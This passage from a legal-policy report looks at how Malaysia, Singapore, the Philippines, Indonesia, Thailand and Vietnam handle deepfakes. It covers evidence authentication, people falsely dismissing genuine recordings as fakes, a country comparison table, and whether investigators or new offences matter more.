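These rules work well against faulty computers and altered files but poorly against deepfakes, because the computer that generated a deepfake was working properly and nobody may have touched the file since. The Philippine Supreme Court's 2001 rules are better suited. They require a video's maker, or another person competent to testify to its accuracy, to identify or authenticate it, which excludes a clip nobody can vouch for. Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese law requires courts to consider whether the data is intact, and Thai and Vietnamese law also refers to how it was created and who originated it. INTERPOL recommends clear guidelines on evidence involving AI and training for prosecutors and judges.

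### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Doubt about whether recordings are real also helps guilty people, who can dismiss a genuine one as a deepfake (the "liar's dividend"). INTERPOL cites a case in which defence lawyers suggested that the plaintiffs' video might be a deepfake because the man in it was a public figure and the subject of many fakes. If courts accepted that argument, famous people could disown almost anything they had said on camera.

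An honest investigation can fail to settle who appears in a video. In 2019, a video appeared to show a Malaysian cabinet minister in bed with another man, which the minister denied. The police said that experts had found the recording genuine, but that facial recognition could not identify the people in it. The minister's critics and supporters could therefore go on believing what they liked.

Existing law covers some false denials that a recording is genuine. Lying under oath about a recording is perjury. Under section 182 of the Malaysian and Singapore penal codes, it is also an offence to give a public servant information one knows to be false, intending that the public servant use official powers to someone's injury. A politician who knowingly reports a genuine video as a deepfake, so that officials will have it removed and investigate the journalist, could face that charge. A politician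 who tells the same lie at a press conference usually could not be charged, though Singapore punishes candidates who make false declarations to the election authorities. A new offence of falsely calling a recording a deepfake would be dangerous, since prosecutors could use it against people who were honestly mistaken, including victims.

### Country by country

The six countries differ more on uncovered conduct and removal times than on tracing, which is difficult for all of them.

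| Country | Keeping a sexual fake of an adult | Invented person who lies to voters | Deadline for removing an intimate fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Videos covered; still pictures probably not | Covered only if the lie interferes with voting | No fixed deadline |
| Singapore | Covered, as is making one | Covered if it states a false fact | 6 or 24 hours for large platforms to respond |
| Philippines | Not covered | Covered if the lie is about how the election is run; wider bill pending | No general deadline |
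| Indonesia | Not covered if for private use | Covered by Article 35 | 24 hours after an official order |
| Thailand | Not covered unless for trade or distribution | Covered by election law | 24 hours after a complaint, under 2022 rules on illegal data |
| Vietnam | Not covered unless meant for distribution | Labelling duty and broad speech offences | 24 hours after an official request |

### Whether the shortage is of investigators

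Many practitioners think the focus on offences is misplaced. Ms Nazreen told The Star that the real deterrent is the certainty of being held accountable, and that police, prosecutors and courts need proper training. Foong Choong Fook, a cybersecurity expert, said in the same article that digital evidence is volatile, that investigators can make it useless by collecting it incorrectly, and that many may lack the training. Both welcomed the bill but cautioned against expecting much from new offences alone.

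Malaysia's figures show that prosecutors already have offences they can use against online fraud. Universiti Malaya (2026) reported 8,014 online fraud charges between January and May 2026, compared with 6,140 in the whole of 2025, so the monthly rate had roughly tripled. Prosecutors brought every charge under existing law, because the bill is not yet in force. The university presents the figures as evidence of a surge in crime, but they do not distinguish people accused of organising scams from those accused only of lending someone a bank account.

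For scams, a government that can fund either a drafting team or a cybercrime laboratory should probably choose the laboratory. Cooperation between police forces should probably also come before new laws, since the Singapore and Hong Kong police recovered money from a deepfake scam without either place needing a new offence. The argument for putting enforcement first is much weaker for intimate images of adults. If a well-trained detective in Manila finds a hundred fake nudes of a man's colleagues on his laptop, none of them shared, and can prove that he made them, there is probably still no offence to charge him with.
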